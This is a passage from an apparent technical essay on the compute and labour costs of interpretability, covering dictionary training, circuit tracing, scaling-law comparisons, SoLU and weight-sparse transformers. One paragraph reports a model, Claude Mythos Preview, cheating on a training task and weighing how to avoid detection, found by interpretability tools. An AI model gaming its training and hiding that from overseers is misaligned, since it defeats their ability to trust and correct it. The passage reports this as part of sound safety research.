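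Storage was a separate burden, since eight billion activations from one point in Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes and the whole project saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 million gigabytes). Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again, so storage saves money for a team that trains many dictionaries on the same data. A team with fewer runs can avoid storage by generating activations during training and then discarding them. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes transcoders for all layers of Qwen3-8B that were trained this way, each on 3.2 billion tokens.

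Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, five times as much as for the first suite, and training over a trillion parameters. The suite includes cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Each feature needs separate decoder weights for every layer it writes to, so for a fixed number of features per layer, the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, used software that skips inactive features and started from dictionaries they had already trained for single layers, but they still trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

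Anthropic developed cross-layer transcoders to trace circuits in its own models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained versions with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using about 16 billion tokens for the largest. They estimated that outside groups would need 210 H100-hours to train one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, and 3,844 to train one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B. At $1 to $2 an hour, the larger run would cost about $4,000 to $8,000, which a university group could afford.

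These estimates assume that the processors reach 50% of their peak speed. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open-source training library, reports a run on Llama-3.2-1B that took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. At 50% of peak, the arithmetic would have taken about 21 GPU-hours. Moving activations between disks and processors probably accounts for some of the difference. A small team will probably pay several times the theoretical price.

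Suites for newer models appeared in 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) introduces open autoencoders for dense and mixture-of-experts models in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* is a far smaller effort that a user uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It covers all 64 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model, but only for text about coding, and nobody appears to have reviewed it.

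The table compares training compute and excludes the compute used to collect activations, except where a total includes it. The figures for the Llama transcoder and the coding suite are estimates from the 6N rule.

| | Features | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small dictionary, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 4 billion | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Coding suite, Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6 million | 110 million per layer | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
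| Cross-layer transcoder, Llama-3.2-1B | 1 million | 300 million | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Cross-layer transcoder, Gemma 2 9B (planning estimate) | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ |
| Gemma Scope | over 30 million | 4–16 billion per dictionary | over 6.3 × 10²² |
| Steerling-8B pretraining | | 1.35 trillion | 6.5 × 10²² |

The cost of training sparse autoencoders varies by a factor of more than 10,000, depending on how much of a model the researcher wants to cover and how well.

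### One laboratory pays and others reuse

Once a laboratory publishes its dictionaries, other researchers only have to run them. Computing the feature strengths takes about 2nM FLOP per token. A small dictionary adds less than 2% to the compute needed to run Gemma 2 2B, and one with a million features roughly doubles it. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page on Hugging Face gives the few lines of code that load a dictionary.

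*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compares new autoencoders, trained on up to 500 million tokens, with existing Gemma Scope dictionaries, trained on 4 to 16 billion. Reusing those dictionaries avoided a second training run on that scale. Explanations can also accumulate for reuse. Neuronpedia (2026) announced in November that it hosted 1.3 million community explanations of neurons.

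Publishing dictionaries spreads the compute used to train them across many projects but doesn't reduce the total. If 100 projects used Gemma Scope, a number chosen for illustration, each project's share would be 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, nearly 2,000 times the compute used for the patching sweep on an 8-billion-parameter model. Someone who wants to study a model without published dictionaries has to train them or use another method. Lieberum and colleagues wrote that the expense of training dictionaries had limited applications outside industry.

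### Hours of work per circuit

A dictionary identifies a model's features, but researchers still have to work out how those features interact. Ameisen and colleagues map the interactions on one prompt with an attribution graph, the kind that Anthropic's circuit-tracing library draws. Even after a program removes the weakest connections, the graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The researchers read the passages that activate each feature, label it, and group features with similar meanings. They describe the grouping as labour-intensive and likely to lose information.

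In 2025, Anthropic estimated that reverse-engineering a circuit took a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, and researchers had found a small number by hand. At three hours each, a million circuits would take 3 million hours, or about 1,700 years of full-time work for one person. Circuits share parts, so later ones might take less time, and few people need every circuit explained. But those few hours cover only one prompt, and the same mechanism may work differently on others.

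The graphs also leave out parts of the computation that more hours of reading would not recover. Ameisen and colleagues treat the attention patterns, which determine where each head copies information from, as given. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, their graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but it didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. Errors in copying the model's computation also appear in the graph as unexplained nodes. On a disguised request for malware, these errors made up nearly all the nodes for the disguised words, so the team couldn't trace why the model refused.

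### Checking that the explanation is true

A transcoder can predict a model's activations correctly but compute them differently from the model. In Amodei's example, a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas in two steps. A "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which then leads to "Austin". A cross-layer transcoder could in principle send "Dallas" and "capital" straight to "Austin" and get the same answer, hiding the middle step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of shortcut in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The usual penalties on active features can encourage the shortcut, because skipping the intermediate feature leaves fewer features active. The evidence from real language models is preliminary.

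Researchers therefore test a graph by changing features in the original model and checking whether later features respond as predicted. Ameisen and colleagues usually saw changes in the expected direction, but they call these tests very coarse. They often changed several features at once and used the layer where the change had the largest effect. Their predictions were reasonably good a few layers later but much worse further on.

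A reverse-engineering budget has to cover the search for good settings and the validation of results as well as the final training run. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) itemises its use of Nvidia's H200, a processor similar to the H100 but with more memory. One transcoder for one layer took about three hours, but the runs and searches for good settings on a single layer of Gemma 3 4B took about 300. Five transcoders covering all the layers took 140 hours. Evaluation used up to about 230 hours, roughly a quarter of the itemised total, along with 50,000 to 80,000 judgements by Claude.

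Testing cannot yet settle the matter, because the field has no agreed way to measure how good a dictionary is. Lieberum and colleagues noted this in 2024, and McDougall and colleagues repeated the point in 2025.

### Models that outsiders cannot open

Some of the most detailed studies are of closed models, and only people with access to the weights could do them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used an autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's base model to study how fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model misbehave more widely. Outsiders can read GPT-4's features in a viewer OpenAI published, but they can't run the GPT-4 autoencoder on new text without the model's activations. Lieberum and colleagues point out that work on proprietary models is harder for other researchers to build on.

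An outsider cannot reverse-engineer a closed model on any budget unless the company grants access. They can instead study an open-weight model and hope that its mechanisms resemble those of the closed one. This is reasonable for simple mechanisms but risky for behaviour that depends on a company's own training methods.

### Whether automation removes the labour

The best objection to these estimates is that AI systems can do much of the reading. McDougall and colleagues replaced human raters with a language model. The model is given passages that activate a feature and passages that don't, and writes an explanation. It then uses the explanation to pick out the activating passages from a shuffled set. If this took 5,000 tokens per feature with an 8-billion-parameter model, labelling Gemma Scope's 30 million features would take 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 4% of the compute for the suite itself.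 AI already saves a lot of labour. Claude made 50,000 to 80,000 judgements for the transcoder comparison, which would have taken a person 830 to 1,330 hours at one minute each.

Labels that are easy to produce can be wrong. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe a feature that responds to "stop" only at the end of phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automatic scoring method gave the explanation "stop" a high score because it mostly measured whether an explanation covered the cases where the feature is active, and gave little weight to false alarms. Gao and colleagues found that checking for false alarms with GPT-4 was extremely expensive, so they used a cheaper, less expressive method. People make similar mistakes when they label features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled features for addition, where they could later check every possible input, and they expect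 worse errors for subjects such as refusals.

In 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which replace the dictionary with text. The method trains Claude to explain its own activations. The explanations helped Anthropic's researchers find the training data that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answer some English questions in other languages. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the explanations indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection. Automated auditors with this tool were better than baseline auditors at finding the cause of a model's misalignment, even without access to the training data. Anthropic released the code and versions for several open models, so outsiders can use the method on those models.

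This is good evidence that automation can shorten an investigation of a particular fault. An auditor needs only one useful lead and can confirm it by other means, such as searching the training data. A complete account of a model requires correct explanations of millions of parts and their interactions, and most of those explanations can't be checked against a training document. Automation also helps the design approach, because its named concepts need the same kind of testing.

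The first premise holds because it claims only that getting started is cheap. Amodei agrees that academics can study many parts of interpretability without huge computing resources, and a group with a few thousand dollars can go well beyond patching and train its own dictionaries. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that understanding a large released model is cheap. Nobody has fully explained such a model, so the cost of doing so is unknown. Gemma Scope, a partial attempt, already took as much compute as pretraining an interpretable model with eight billion parameters.

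## What it takes to show that an interpretable architecture is competitive

Guide Labs has pretrained an interpretable model with eight billion parameters, but that doesn't show that its architecture is competitive. To show that, a team has to compare the model with what a standard transformer would have achieved with the same resources. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Softmax Linear Units* that making a model interpretable is trivial without this comparison, because anyone can replace a network with a linear regression that is easy to read and performs badly. They also doubt that companies would pay millions of dollars more to train a model that performs equally well, even if it were far more interpretable.

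### What "competitive" can mean

For a language model, the word has at least four meanings, each relative to a standard model:

- Equal loss: the new model reaches the same loss with the same training compute.
- Equal running cost: at that loss, it costs no more per token to run.
- Equal benchmark scores: it does as well on tests of knowledge, reasoning or coding.
- Equal response to fine-tuning: further training on a new task improves it by as much.

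A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues pretrained ten architectures on the same text and then fine-tuned them on language tasks. Three of the models finished pretraining with the same loss but scored very differently after fine-tuning.

| | Standard transformer | Funnel Transformer | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|
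| Parameters | 738 million | 2.9 billion | 2.9 billion |
| Pretraining loss | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Compute per forward pass (standard = 1) | 1 | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 78.3 | 68.0 | 58.9 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 88.6 | 83.7 | 65.7 |

The Funnel Transformer shortens the sequence as it passes through the layers, and the MLP-Mixer replaces attention with a learned mixing of positions. Both have the same loss as a standard transformer, but the Mixer scored almost 20 points lower than the standard transformer on SuperGLUE.

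The cost of running a model depends on its speed as well as its FLOP count. Tay and colleagues' large Universal Transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly, needed 20% fewer FLOP per pass than the large standard model but completed fewer than half as many training steps per second. Model size also matters. If an architecture matches the standard model's loss at every training budget but needs 50% more parameters, then by the 2N rule every token takes 50% more compute to generate for as long as the model is in service.

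An average loss can also hide weaknesses. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 transformers to track how performance gaps between test sets change with scale, and found that averages obscure those gaps. An interpretable model could match its rival's average loss while doing better on news articles and worse on code.

Developers mostly sell assistants, so they care about how well a pretrained model can perform after post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the benchmark accuracy that current post-training methods can reach from a given pretraining budget, by fitting a curve to the upper range of scores at each budget across several thousand evaluation results. An interpretable model that scored well below this curve after post-training would be uncompetitive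 for most developers, whatever its pretraining loss.

Researchers usually start with equal loss for equal compute, because they can measure loss precisely even in very small models.

### The IsoFLOP comparison

The standard way to compare losses is an IsoFLOP sweep, in which a team trains models of several sizes with the same total compute. The full procedure goes like this:

1. Choose several compute budgets, for example five between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.
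2. At each budget, train several sizes of model. By the 6N rule, a larger model has to see less text. With 10²⁰ FLOP, a model with 500 million parameters can train on about 33 billion tokens, and one with 2 billion parameters on about 8 billion.
3. Plot the loss at each budget against the logarithm of model size. The points form a U, because the smallest models have too little capacity and the largest have seen too little text. Fit the parabola L = a(log N − log N\*)² + L\*, whose lowest point gives the best size N\* and the best loss L\* for that budget.
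4. Fit a scaling law through the lowest points, such as L\* = A × C^(−α), where C is the compute budget.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for a well-tuned standard transformer with the same data and tokenizer.
6. Use the new architecture's scaling law to predict the loss of a much larger run, then carry out that run and check the prediction.

If the two curves have the same exponent α, the efficiency penalty k is the same at every scale. If the new architecture's loss falls more slowly, k grows with scale, so a penalty too small to notice in small models becomes significant in large ones.

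Step 2 takes many runs. Madsen and colleagues used four budgets, with four to six model sizes at each, for every architecture they compared. Training one model per budget at a fixed ratio of, say, 20 tokens per parameter would cost less, but Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) show in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that this makes a common form of scaling law hard to fit reliably. In that form, one term shrinks as the model grows and another shrinks as the amount of text grows. If the ratio never changes, model size and text always increase together. The two terms also tend to shrink at nearly the same rate, so their effects can barely be separated, and small errors in the data can greatly change the estimate of how much each contributes.

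### From a loss gap to a compute gap

Loss falls so slowly with compute that a small difference in loss can represent a large difference in efficiency. For their standard autoregressive transformer, Madsen and colleagues estimated α at 0.060. Suppose that a new architecture follows the same curve but has a loss that is higher by a fraction g at every budget. It catches up when k times as much compute cancels the difference:

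(1 + g) × k^(−0.06) = 1, so k = (1 + g)^(1/0.06) ≈ (1 + g)^16.7.

k is about 1.2 when the loss is 1% higher, 1.4 when it is 2% higher, 2.3 at 5% and 4.9 at 10%. An architecture that needs ten times the compute (k = 10) has a loss only 15% higher than the standard one at the same budget.

Small runs therefore need careful measurement. If the standard model's loss is 3.00, an architecture with a penalty of 1.2 has a loss of 3.03. An error of 0.01 in either loss changes the estimated penalty by about 6%. Such errors can come from the random initial weights or the order of the training text, so a careful team repeats some runs with different random seeds. Tuning matters as much, because if a badly chosen learning rate raises the standard model's loss by 1%, an architecture with a true penalty of 1.2 will appear to have no penalty.

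Extrapolation magnifies errors in the exponent. The 90% confidence interval on Madsen and colleagues' exponent is ±0.002. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, an error of 0.002 shifts the predicted loss by 1.4%, which is equivalent to changing compute by about 26%.

The conversion also assumes that loss can keep falling towards zero. Because text is partly unpredictable, many scaling laws include a floor that loss can't fall below, however much compute is used. On an invented curve with a floor of 1.8 and the same slope as above at a loss of 3.0, closing a 1% gap at that loss again takes about 1.2 times the compute. After 1,500 times as much compute, the loss has fallen to 2.2, and closing a 1% gap takes 1.4 times the compute, because training can remove less of the remaining loss.

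### The bill for a full demonstration

Before the sweeps, a team has to settle on a design using ablations, which are training runs that change or remove one component to see what difference it makes. It then pays for two sweeps and the large run, and ideally for a standard model of the same size trained on the same data. Without that standard model, the team has to compare its own with other developers' models and can't tell whether a difference comes from the architecture or the training data.

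The table lists the compute needed for a hypothetical demonstration in which the large run takes 10²³ FLOP. Each sweep trains five model sizes at each of five compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The GPU-hours are for H100s running at 40% of peak speed.

| | Compute (FLOP) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ablations at 10²⁰ FLOP each | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 1,400 |
| Sweep of the interpretable architecture | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 1,500 |
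| Sweep of the standard architecture | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 1,500 |
| Large interpretable model | 10²³ | 70,000 |
| Matched standard model | 10²³ | 70,000 |
| Total | 2.1 × 10²³ | about 145,000 |

At the earlier rental price of $1 to $2 an hour, the total is roughly $145,000 to $290,000, before salaries, failed large runs and evaluation. Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* describes scaling-law studies as expensive, but here the two sweeps together cost only $3,000 to $6,000. The two large runs take 45 times as much compute as the sweeps. Training the matched standard model nearly doubles the total cost and adds only a fair comparison, so a small team would be tempted to leave it out.

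This assumes an efficiency penalty of 1. With a penalty of 2.3, the interpretable model would need 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP to match the standard one, which would add between $90,000 and $180,000 to the cost.

A run of 10²³ FLOP is also modest by commercial standards. By the earlier estimate, Meta used about seven times as much compute to train Llama-3.1-8B. It trained the model on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, far more than is optimal for that training budget, which makes sense for a developer who wants a small model that is cheap to run. An IsoFLOP sweep compares architectures near their best size for each training budget, so architectures that tie in the sweep may not tie when trained on as many tokens per parameter as Llama-3.1-8B.

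### When small models mislead

A team can't stop after the sweeps, because small models don't reliably predict how large ones will perform. Tay and colleagues tested this on about 100 models with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters, though the largest dense model had only about 3 billion. They found that the best architecture at one scale was often not the best at another.

An architecture's results at a small size may not hold at a larger one. The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, beat the standard transformer on SuperGLUE by 66.2 to 65.3 at the small size but lost by 70.5 to 74.0 at the next size up. The Performer, which replaces standard attention with an approximation that needs less computation on long texts, hardly benefited from scale. Its loss fell from 2.23 to 2.16 between the base and large sizes, while the standard transformer's fell from 1.75 to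 1.61. ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer, did worse on the fine-tuned tasks as it grew.

The standard transformer improved fastest with compute, even though other designs beat it at particular sizes. Architectures that kept most of its structure, such as one with a different kind of MLP, scaled almost as well. Tay and colleagues advised caution before starting an expensive run with a design that drastically changes attention. They suggested that this risk might explain why most leading language models had fairly conventional architectures.

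None of the ten architectures was an attempt at interpretability, so the study is only indirect evidence about the design approach. Its results suggest that adding a concept module after ordinary transformer layers is less risky than replacing attention. The study also has weaknesses as a scaling comparison, because the team trained every model for the same number of steps instead of finding the best size for each budget, and used one optimiser set-up throughout, which may have suited some designs better than others.

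Tay and colleagues found that the Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model, improved with compute at less than half the rate of the standard transformer. They warned that they had scaled up its largest version badly, and mixture-of-experts models have since become some of the most capable open-weight models. A poor result at large scale can therefore mean that nobody has yet learned how to train the architecture. A team testing an unfamiliar interpretable design could get a poor result for the same reason, and a second attempt would cost as much as the first.

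### A forecast across a factor of 300

More recent work shows that a scaling law fitted to small models can accurately predict the loss of a much larger one. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, which describes one model in the Delphi family, reports a test by Will Held and the Marin community, who train language models in the open. In 2026 they fitted a scaling law to small Delphi models and registered a prediction of the largest model's final loss before they trained it. That model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens, using 10²³ FLOP. Its final loss came within 0.2% of the prediction. By the earlier conversion, an error of 0.2% corresponds to only about 3% of compute.

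Marin says the forecast used 300 times less compute than the large run. Held's title gives the same factor as the distance beyond the fitted range, so the factor probably compares the large run with the biggest runs in the fit, at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, rather than with the whole sweep. The whole sweep would still be a small part of the cost. If a team could rely on forecasts this accurate for both architectures, it could skip both large runs in the table and spend $4,400 to $8,800 on the sweeps and ablations, which a university group could afford.

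Delphi is a strong result because the team committed to its prediction in advance, but its models use a well-understood design, Alibaba's Qwen 3 architecture, which is a standard dense transformer. The team worked out rules for adjusting the learning rate and other settings as the models grew. An unfamiliar architecture may need different rules, and finding them takes more ablations. Forecasts for interpretable models also have a shorter track record. Madsen and colleagues' prediction for Steerling-8B was about 4% too low, which is equivalent to a factor of two in compute by the same conversion.

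Benchmark accuracy is harder to forecast than loss. Marin found that accuracy stays close to chance below about 10²¹ FLOP, even while the model assigns steadily more probability to correct answers. The team therefore forecasts that probability first, then converts it into accuracy with a curve fitted to other models. Measuring accuracy directly requires runs of at least 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly 700 GPU-hours each under the table's assumptions.

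Delphi could also lower the cost of the design approach more directly. Marin has published its sweep, its large models and the code that reproduces their training data. A team that trained an interpretable architecture on the same data with the same tokenizer could use Marin's models as its standard baseline. This would save the team one of the sweeps and the matched large run, cutting the bill in the table by about half. Open-weight releases subsidize reverse-engineering in the same way, but here the team would still have to pay for its own large model.

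### Softmax linear units

Anthropic ran one of the earliest large tests of an architecture meant to make language models easier to reverse-engineer. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues replaced the activation function in the MLP, the step that decides how strongly each neuron responds. The usual function treats each neuron separately. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the neurons compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

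Here x is the list of inputs to the neurons, and softmax turns it into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest inputs. If one neuron has an input of 4 and three others have 0, the first neuron's output stays close to 4. If all four have an input of 1, each output shrinks to 0.25. A feature represented by one neuron therefore keeps its strength, while a feature spread over many neurons loses most of it. The researchers hoped that this would discourage superposition and give each neuron a single meaning.

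SoLU alone made neurons look more interpretable, but the models performed like standard ones 30% to 50% smaller, and performance suffered more in larger models. The team then eliminated this loss by adding a normalisation step after SoLU that rescales the whole list of outputs to a standard spread. In models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, each SoLU model matched a standard model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size, and training slowed by less than 1%. Benchmark results were similar overall, with SoLU better at arithmetic and worse on the trivia test TriviaQA. The researchers had not tuned any settings for SoLU, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the standard model.

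To measure interpretability, the researchers showed evaluators passages of text that strongly activated a neuron. The evaluators had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations, without knowing which kind of model the neuron came from. In the four smaller models, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 50-billion-parameter model, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

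The true gain in the largest model could be zero. The evaluators judged 60 neurons from each model, so the standard error of the difference is about 9 percentage points, as large as the difference itself. The smaller models showed a gain of 25 points at four sizes, which is far too consistent to be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated ideas that take longer than two minutes to recognise, or that the benefit of SoLU fades in very deep models. Their second-largest model, with about 12 billion parameters, still showed a strong gain, so a team that had stopped at that size would have reported a clear success.

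Even in the smaller models, the gain in interpretability was partial. SoLU shrinks features that are spread over many neurons, but the normalisation step enlarges them again, so later layers can still use them. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this is part of the reason performance recovered. One of them sorted about a thousand examples by hand for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalisation, far more of the weak activations had nothing to do with those words. The check was informal and not blinded, but the researchers thought the effect was striking enough to be real. Someone who looked only at the clear neurons might think they understood the whole layer while missing much of what it computes.

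The researchers later lost confidence in their test as well. It used only passages that activated a neuron strongly, and further experiments made them doubt that a neuron with one clear meaning at high activation has only that meaning at low activation. They concluded that the test was probably a poor guide for choosing architectures.

### Measuring interpretability at scale

At 50 billion parameters, SoLU was still competitive on capability, but its interpretability gain was smaller than in smaller models. A team proposing an interpretable architecture has to show that it stays interpretable at scale, in addition to the capability results expected of any new architecture. The field has no agreed way to measure whether it does.

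Teams tend to measure what their design is supposed to improve. Elhage and colleagues counted readable neurons, while Gao and colleagues compared the sizes of circuits in sparse and dense models. Madsen and colleagues scored their concept module in four ways, including how much of a prediction passes through its concepts. A standard transformer has no concept module, so it can't be given these scores as a baseline. These measures don't show whether a model with small circuits is easier to understand than one with accurate concept labels.

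A score is also weak evidence if it measures what the model was trained to do. Three of Madsen and colleagues' four scores test properties that the training loss directly rewards, so improvement with scale may only mean that larger models fit their objectives better. For the fourth, a language model judges whether the words that a concept makes more likely fit the concept's label. This score is more independent because training doesn't directly reward that fit.

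The most capable model may not be the most interpretable. In Madsen and colleagues' sweep, the fit between labels and words improved mainly with more training text, while concept detection improved mainly with more parameters. A team with a fixed budget therefore has to decide which kind of interpretability it wants, and it can't use the lowest point of an IsoFLOP curve to make that choice.

Judging neurons by hand is cheap compared with training. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 9 points at the usual 5% significance level, Elhage and colleagues would have needed about 450 neurons from each model, or 15 to 30 hours of reading. More reading would have reduced sampling error, but the test would still have ignored weak activations.

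Researchers also disagree on how to judge a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, so reverse-engineering has the same problem with validity. But they can try a new measure on any released model of any size. Someone who designs an architecture has to train a model at each size before measuring anything, and a loss forecast can't replace that model. To look for a decline like SoLU's, a team would have to pretrain its own model with about 50 billion parameters. At Delphi's ratio of 24 tokens per parameter, that takes 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 250,000 GPU-hours.

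## Weight-sparse transformers: a model that is costly to train and to run

SoLU models were about as efficient as standard ones, but their neurons became only slightly more readable at the largest size. In a study OpenAI released in November 2025, Gao and colleagues instead gave up efficiency for interpretability by forcing nearly all of a transformer's weights to zero. The resulting circuits were much smaller than those in dense models. The researchers estimated that the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as equally capable dense ones.

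### Training with nearly every weight at zero

The models follow the design of GPT-2. Most have eight layers and represent each token as a list of 2,048 numbers, or channels. Training starts from a dense model and repeats three steps:

1. Adjust all the weights to reduce the prediction error, as in ordinary training.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the entries farthest from zero and set the rest to zero.
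3. Move on to the next batch of text, keeping slightly fewer entries than before.

The number of weights kept usually falls during the first half of training and then stays constant. The sparsest models keep about 1 weight in 1,000. A weight at zero can become nonzero again because step 1 still calculates an update for it. If that update is larger than the smallest weight kept, the smallest weight is set to zero instead, so the model learns which connections to keep as well as their strengths.

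In a dense model of this width, each MLP neuron takes input from all 2,048 channels, and the model can spread a concept thinly across hundreds of them. In a sparse model, a neuron has at most a few dozen connections, so spreading a concept uses up connections needed for something else. The team also limited activations, allowing about one in four to be nonzero. It left one part dense, a table of how likely each token is to follow each other token. People can read this table directly, and it stores common pairs so the sparse weights don't have to.

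The training text was Python code written by two of OpenAI's own models, so the results come from models with a much narrower task than a general language model's. About 10 billion tokens were especially simple, repetitive code, and another 25 billion were closer to ordinary Python. The researchers hoped that simple code would make circuits visible in small models, but they didn't test how much it helped.

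### Searching for the smallest circuit

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each with a choice between two continuations. In one, the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to them differently.

For each task, a pruning program looks for the smallest circuit that can do it. The program gives every node an on/off switch and trains the switches while leaving the model's weights alone. It minimises

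task loss + λ × (number of nodes switched on),

where λ sets the price of each extra node. A node that is off outputs its average value over the training data. The team usually compared circuits with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation (e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86). The search is sensitive to its settings, so the team ran it 256 times for each combination of model and task. Measuring one model on all 20 tasks at that rate takes 5,120 pruning runs.

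The 16-fold difference in circuit size comes from comparing sparse models with dense models that are equally capable but far cheaper.

Among the sparse models, keeping fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening a model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant made circuits smaller and predictions better, because those weights could go in more possible positions. Training on more text also improved predictions but generally made circuits larger.

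### Three circuits interpreted by hand

The researchers interpreted circuits for three tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. In the quotation-mark circuit, the attention head that finds the opening mark and copies its type works with three quantities:

- a key at each earlier position, which here is the signal for any opening mark;
- a query at the current position, which here is always about the same positive number;
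- a value at each earlier position, which here is the signed signal for the type of mark.

The head multiplies the query by each key, and the product sets how much it copies from each position. Because the query hardly changes, the keys determine these amounts, and the head copies mainly from the opening mark.

Replacing the query with a constant raised the loss on the whole training distribution by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for removing it, so the constant accounts for about 82% of what the query contributes. The two MLP neurons, the shared query-key channel and the value channel have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The team thought someone might be able to find this circuit without having a task in mind, because there are so few connections to check.

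The bracket circuit allowed a stronger test, because the researchers could use it to predict the model's mistakes. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head uses a high average to detect a nested list. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and lead the model to mistake a flat list for a nested one, and this also happened in the sparse model.

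This circuit was harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. They only partly explain how the model performs the third task, tracking whether a variable is a set or a string. The method explains some simple behaviours very clearly, but the work was already getting harder within a set of toy tasks.

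### Whether the small circuits are real

Pruning can produce a circuit that does the task differently from the original model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

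Drori then used the pruning program to look for a circuit that predicts "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There is no reason to expect the full model to do this, but the program found about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. A circuit for choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes. The program can apparently create a behaviour by deleting nodes, rather than find one the full model already has.

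Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first person. The pruning examples always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by using only the second name and choosing the opposite gender. Drori ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that met the target loss. Many of them failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the original model gave the right pronoun a probability of 81% on such sentences.

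Drori blames the pruning program, not sparse training. The experiments set deleted nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues held them at their average, which Drori suspects is more faithful, so the original circuits may have less of this problem. But Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which values that supposedly mean the same thing must be interchangeable. The 16-fold figure measures the size of the circuits that pruning finds, which may differ from the size of the mechanisms the models use.

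Sparse models also did better on a test that doesn't rely on pruning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and recorded where the predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring it only where the rule didn't apply recovered at most 25%.

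| Model | Weights explained, one new sample of text | Weights explained, stricter test on ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover nonzero weights in the MLPs. Drori's two models share an architecture, so the gap between them is good evidence that sparsity itself helps. The absolute numbers are less reliable, because changing the language model that writes the rules moved them by up to 30 percentage points, although the ranking stayed the same. Even in the best model, 85% of the sampled weights failed the stricter test. Some may have failed because the rules mostly use a few neighbouring tokens. A successful rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

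### Why a GPU cannot easily skip the zeros

In principle, a model that keeps 1 weight in 1,000 and sets the rest to zero needs only a thousandth of the multiplications, because multiplying by zero contributes nothing. But a GPU running its normal programs still does the multiplications by zero.

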